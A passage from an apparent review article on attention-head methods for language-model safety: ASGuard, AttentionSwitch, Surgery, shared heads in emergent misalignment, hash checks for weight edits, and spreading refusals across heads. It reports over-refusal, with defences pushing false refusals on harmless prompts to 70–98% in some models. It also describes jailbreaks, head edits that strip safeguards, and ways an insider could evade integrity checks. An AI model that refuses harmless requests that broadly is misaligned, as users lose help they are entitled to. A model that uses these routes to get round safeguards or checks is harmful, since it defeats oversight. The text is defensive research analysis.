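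A head edit therefore saves effort for someone who can already fine-tune an open model, more than it lets them do anything new. Casper and colleagues expect that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so developers can only try to increase the effort required. They report that leaving whole scientific fields out of the training data gives more durable protection, but that filtering is much less effective for simple tendencies such as refusing harmful requests.

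Other defences act during or after fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues point out that these need a provider who controls the process, so they suit hosted models but not open weights.

### Repairing one weakness with head scales

A provider can also adjust heads to strengthen refusals. Chat models often refuse a harmful request but comply when the user rewords it in the past tense, and Park and colleagues designed ASGuard to repair this weakness.

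They first compare how the model processes rewordings that succeed and ones it still refuses, then select the heads that matter only when the attack succeeds. Ablating these heads lowered the attack's success rate by 4 to 13 percentage points, compared with 1 or 2 for random heads.

Next, they give every entry of each selected head's output its own scale and train only these scales until the model refuses. This works better than ablation but can damage the model. Gemma 2 9B's MMLU score fell from 72.2% to 50.3%.

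In the final step, the researchers hold the scales fixed while they fine-tune the rest of the model on refusals, then remove the scales. The vulnerable heads can't contribute as usual during this training, so the model has to learn a way of refusing that doesn't depend on them.

The table gives percentages before and after the full procedure. The false refusals come from OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful.

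| Model | Attack success | False refusals | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42 → 8 | 28.9 → 66.8 | 68.2 → 68.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51 → 8 | 12.9 → 70.5 | 74.2 → 74.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38 → 19 | 70.5 → 88.0 | 72.2 → 72.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 28 → 9 | 43.5 → 69.2 | 60.5 → 60.6 |

The models kept their knowledge but refused to answer much more often. Qwen's refusal rate on these harmless prompts rose from about one in eight to seven in ten. Ordinary fine-tuning on refusals could be even worse. On Qwen, it stopped the attack completely but raised false refusals to 98.5%.

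Park and colleagues describe the repair as surgical, but these figures seem inconsistent with that. In Llama, the repair also reduced the success rate of GCG, an unrelated attack that adds an optimised string of tokens to the prompt, from 15% to 1%. They take this as a sign that the defence generalises, but a model that refuses more of everything would produce the same result.

A repeat of the search on the repaired Llama found only one of the original heads. A simple classifier could still identify the prompt's tense from several of the others, sometimes slightly better than before. These heads apparently still detect the past tense, but this no longer interferes with refusal.

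### Scales that depend on the prompt

Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ATTENTIONSWITCH*, leave all the model's weights unchanged and compute a new gain for each selected head at every token of the prompt:

`g = exp(λ · tanh(q·w / √d + b))`

Here `q` is the head's query, rescaled to a standard size, and *d* is its length. The vector `w` and the number `b` are learned. With λ = log 5, the gain lies between 1/5 and 5. If the expression in brackets is 0, the head keeps its normal strength. The gain is about 3.4 if the expression is 1 and about 0.29 if it is −1.

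The method learns which 20% of the heads to change and how strongly at the same time. In Llama 3.1 8B, that means about 205 heads with 129 learned numbers each, or about 26,000 numbers in total. Thirty training examples were enough for good results. Half were harmful requests paired with refusals, and half were harmless requests paired with the model's usual answers.

The researchers then tested 2,115 new harmful prompts, made up of plain requests and eight kinds of jailbreak. The table gives percentages without and with the defence after training on 30 examples. For this test, they measured false refusals on 250 harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to shoot a goal in football.

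| Model | Harmful prompts not rejected | False refusals | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.5 → 0.4 | 7.6 → 13.2 | 53.1 → 53.6 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 38.3 → 7.9 | 18.0 → 17.6 | 49.2 → 49.5 |
| OpenChat 3.5 7B | 56.8 → 8.4 | 4.0 → 4.4 | 63.5 → 64.0 |
| Vicuna 13B | 22.2 → 0.2 | 10.8 → 10.8 | 50.4 → 48.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 14.2 → 0.1 | 2.8 → 4.4 | 72.2 → 72.7 |

False refusals hardly changed except in Llama. But these questions are easier than OR-Bench-Hard's, as the undefended Llama's 7.6% false refusal rate shows, so the figures aren't directly comparable with ASGuard's.

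Obidov and colleagues also ran ASGuard on their own tests. With 30 examples, it let through an average of 20.5% of harmful prompts, compared with 28.8% for undefended models and 3.4% for AttentionSwitch. The tests were hard for ASGuard because they covered nine kinds of harmful prompt at once, and its designers built it to repair one known weakness.

Attackers who tailored their prompts to the defended model did better. On average, 14.8% of their prompts got through AttentionSwitch, compared with 40.8% without a defence. Against DeepSeek, one of the two tailored attacks still succeeded 28.5% of the time.

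The researchers also trained a version with constant gains, which a developer could store as a weight edit, unlike gains that vary with the prompt. This version let through 17.1% of harmful prompts, compared with 3.4% for the varying gains. The increase was small for Llama but large for OpenChat, where 43.7% got through. For some models, then, much of the protection comes from adjusting the heads to each prompt.

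Like Khan's lock, this defence needs extra code, which anyone with the files can leave out. Obidov and colleagues assume that attackers can only send prompts. ASGuard's repair is part of the weights, but people with the files could reverse it, as they could other weight edits.

### Protecting a fine-tuning service

Customers who fine-tune a hosted model may include harmful examples in their data, by accident or on purpose. *Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty to the provider's training to limit the damage. The penalty uses attention sinks, the tokens that attract a large share of attention regardless of their meaning.

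For each head, the researchers measure the average share of attention that other tokens give to the sink. They do this once for harmful requests with harmful answers and once for harmful requests with refusals. The difference is the head's sink divergence, `d_h`, and training minimises

`error on the customer's data + λ · average over heads of max(0, d_h)`

A head therefore adds to the penalty only if it attends to the sink more on harmful answers than on refusals.

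In the main test, a customer uploads 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful and the rest from GSM8K. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to 27.6% of malicious requests. With Surgery, the rate was 8.9%, and GSM8K accuracy was 68.5% instead of 64.7%. With the best competing defence, the rate was 14.8%. Surgery also lowered the rate from 27.3% to 8.2% in Gemma 2 9B and from 27.3% to 11.3% in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, but Gemma's accuracy of 77.1% was about five points below the best competitor's. Neither the harmful-answer rate nor task accuracy measures false refusals.

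These results are more convincing than Liu and colleagues' explanation for them, which is that heads with positive divergence help the model learn harmful behaviour. The penalty may work for a different reason. When they raised the harmful share of the data from zero to a half in one experiment, the number of such heads rose only from 553 to 580. They also contradict themselves about the effect of switching these heads off, writing in one place that harmful answers become rarer and in another that they become more common.

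### Do misaligned models share the same heads?

Fine-tuning a model on bad advice about one subject can make it give harmful or hostile answers about many other subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. If this misbehaviour always depended on the same heads, a provider could inspect those heads in every customised model.

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of Qwen 2.5 3B, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous extreme-sports advice. In each copy, they looked for a direction in the residual stream that separates misaligned answers from acceptable ones. They then put each attention head's fine-tuned output into the original model and measured how far this moved the residual stream in that direction.

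Three heads were among the top five in all three copies. If someone drew three lists of five at random from the 368 candidate heads, the chance of even one head appearing on every list would be about 1 in 1,000. But the lists aren't fully independent, because the copies share a base model and the researchers ranked the heads in each copy using the same pairs of answers.

In a stronger test, the outputs of each copy's top five heads were replaced with those of the original model. The share of misaligned answers fell from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical copy, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial copy and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports copy. Replacing the outputs of random heads in the same layers gave rates of 33.5%, 55.3% and 42.6%, respectively. The answers stayed coherent, and scores on 30 simple mathematics questions changed by at most one question.

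These heads clearly contribute to the misbehaviour, but some of it remained without them. The intervention also isn't a weight edit, because it needs the original model to run alongside the fine-tuned one. The closest weight edit would be to copy the five heads' original parameters back into each fine-tuned copy, but the result might differ because fine-tuning also changed the rest of the model. The test used nine prompts and one base model, which is too little to justify inspecting only these heads for misalignment.

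### Detecting an edit

A host can compare a model file's cryptographic hash with that of a trusted copy to check whether someone has changed the file. The hash is a short code computed from all the bytes in the file, so changing even one of eight billion weights gives a different hash.

*BadEngram* (2026) describes a checker based on this idea. The developer signs a list containing the hash of every file in an approved version of the model. Before loading the model, the host's software verifies the signature, recomputes the hashes, and rejects the model if any file is missing, added or changed. In a test on a full production model, the checker accepted the original and rejected a copy with six altered blocks of weights.

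This check can't catch files that were already malicious when the developer signed them, files signed by an attacker who has taken over the signing system, or changes made to the weights after loading. An insider at a host might be able to make such changes in memory. Hashing is also slow for very large models, which can exceed 100 gigabytes. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes running integrity checks on GPUs, the chips that run the models, and using the hardware to authenticate the result.

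A different hash shows that a file has changed but not what the change does. Reordering the heads in a layer and ablating one universal head both change the hash, but reordering doesn't affect the model's behaviour, while ablation can ruin many abilities. An inspector with a trusted copy can compare the weights directly and easily recognise a head gain, because it multiplies every number in one output slice by the same factor.

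Hashes are less useful for copies that are supposed to differ, such as fine-tuned or compressed versions. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) instead looks for evidence of a model's ancestry in its weights. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and Zhang (2026) identify a model by how its internal vectors change from layer to layer, and their method still works after fine-tuning, pruning or reordering of the parameters. This helps prove that a copy comes from a particular model, but a method that tolerates pruning would probably also match a copy with five heads switched off to the original.

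The remaining option is to test the model's behaviour, which is the only option for API users because they can't see the files. General benchmarks aren't enough, because a selective edit such as the five-head ablation in Llama 3.1 8B hardly changes the scores on them. Fifty GSM8K questions would be enough to detect that edit, because it lowers the score by 41 points, about six times the standard error of a test that size.

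The hard part is knowing which ability to test. A company that relies on a model for invoices should test arithmetic, and one that offers a public chatbot should test whether it refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. Repeating the same tests over time could also reveal a change to a hosted model, though the host may have had a legitimate reason for it.

### Should refusals depend on a few heads?

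Huang and colleagues see the concentration of refusals in a few heads as a weakness, even when attackers can't edit the weights. They found that these heads contribute much less to refusal on jailbreak prompts than on plain harmful requests, which suggests that jailbreaks work partly by bypassing those heads.

To spread refusals over more attention heads, the researchers fine-tuned the model on refusals while randomly switching off about half of its heads at each step. Since any head could be missing when the model had to refuse, it couldn't depend on a particular few. They also trained it on ordinary instructions with every head on. After this training, harmful answers increased much more slowly as the researchers removed heads.

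Before training, four jailbreak attacks produced harmful answers from the four tested models 38–100% of the time. After training, the attacks succeeded at most 2% of the time on three of the models and up to 21% on Qwen 2 7B. False refusals on OR-Bench-Hard changed by less than 2.5 points, although they were already high in some models, such as 79% in Llama 2. MMLU scores fell by at most 1.2 points. The comparison is with the original models, so some of the gain may come from the additional refusal training and not from spreading refusals across heads.

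Refusals that depend on a few heads could, on the other hand, be easier to monitor and repair. ASGuard and the work on misaligned models both show that researchers can find heads that affect safety. But ASGuard's repair greatly increased false refusals, and AttentionSwitch worked best when it adjusted 20–30% of all heads. It rejected 82% of harmful prompts on average when it adjusted 1% of heads, compared with 98% when it adjusted 20%. An effective repair may therefore need to adjust many more heads than the few most important ones.

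The case for spreading refusals across attention heads is stronger for hosted models than for open-wethe ones. It makes a hosted model harder to attack with prompts, and the provider can still monitor the heads' combined output in the residual stream. With open weights, it would make edits to a few heads less effective, but there is little reason to expect it to prevent fine-tuning from removing refusals, since fine-tuning can change every head at once.
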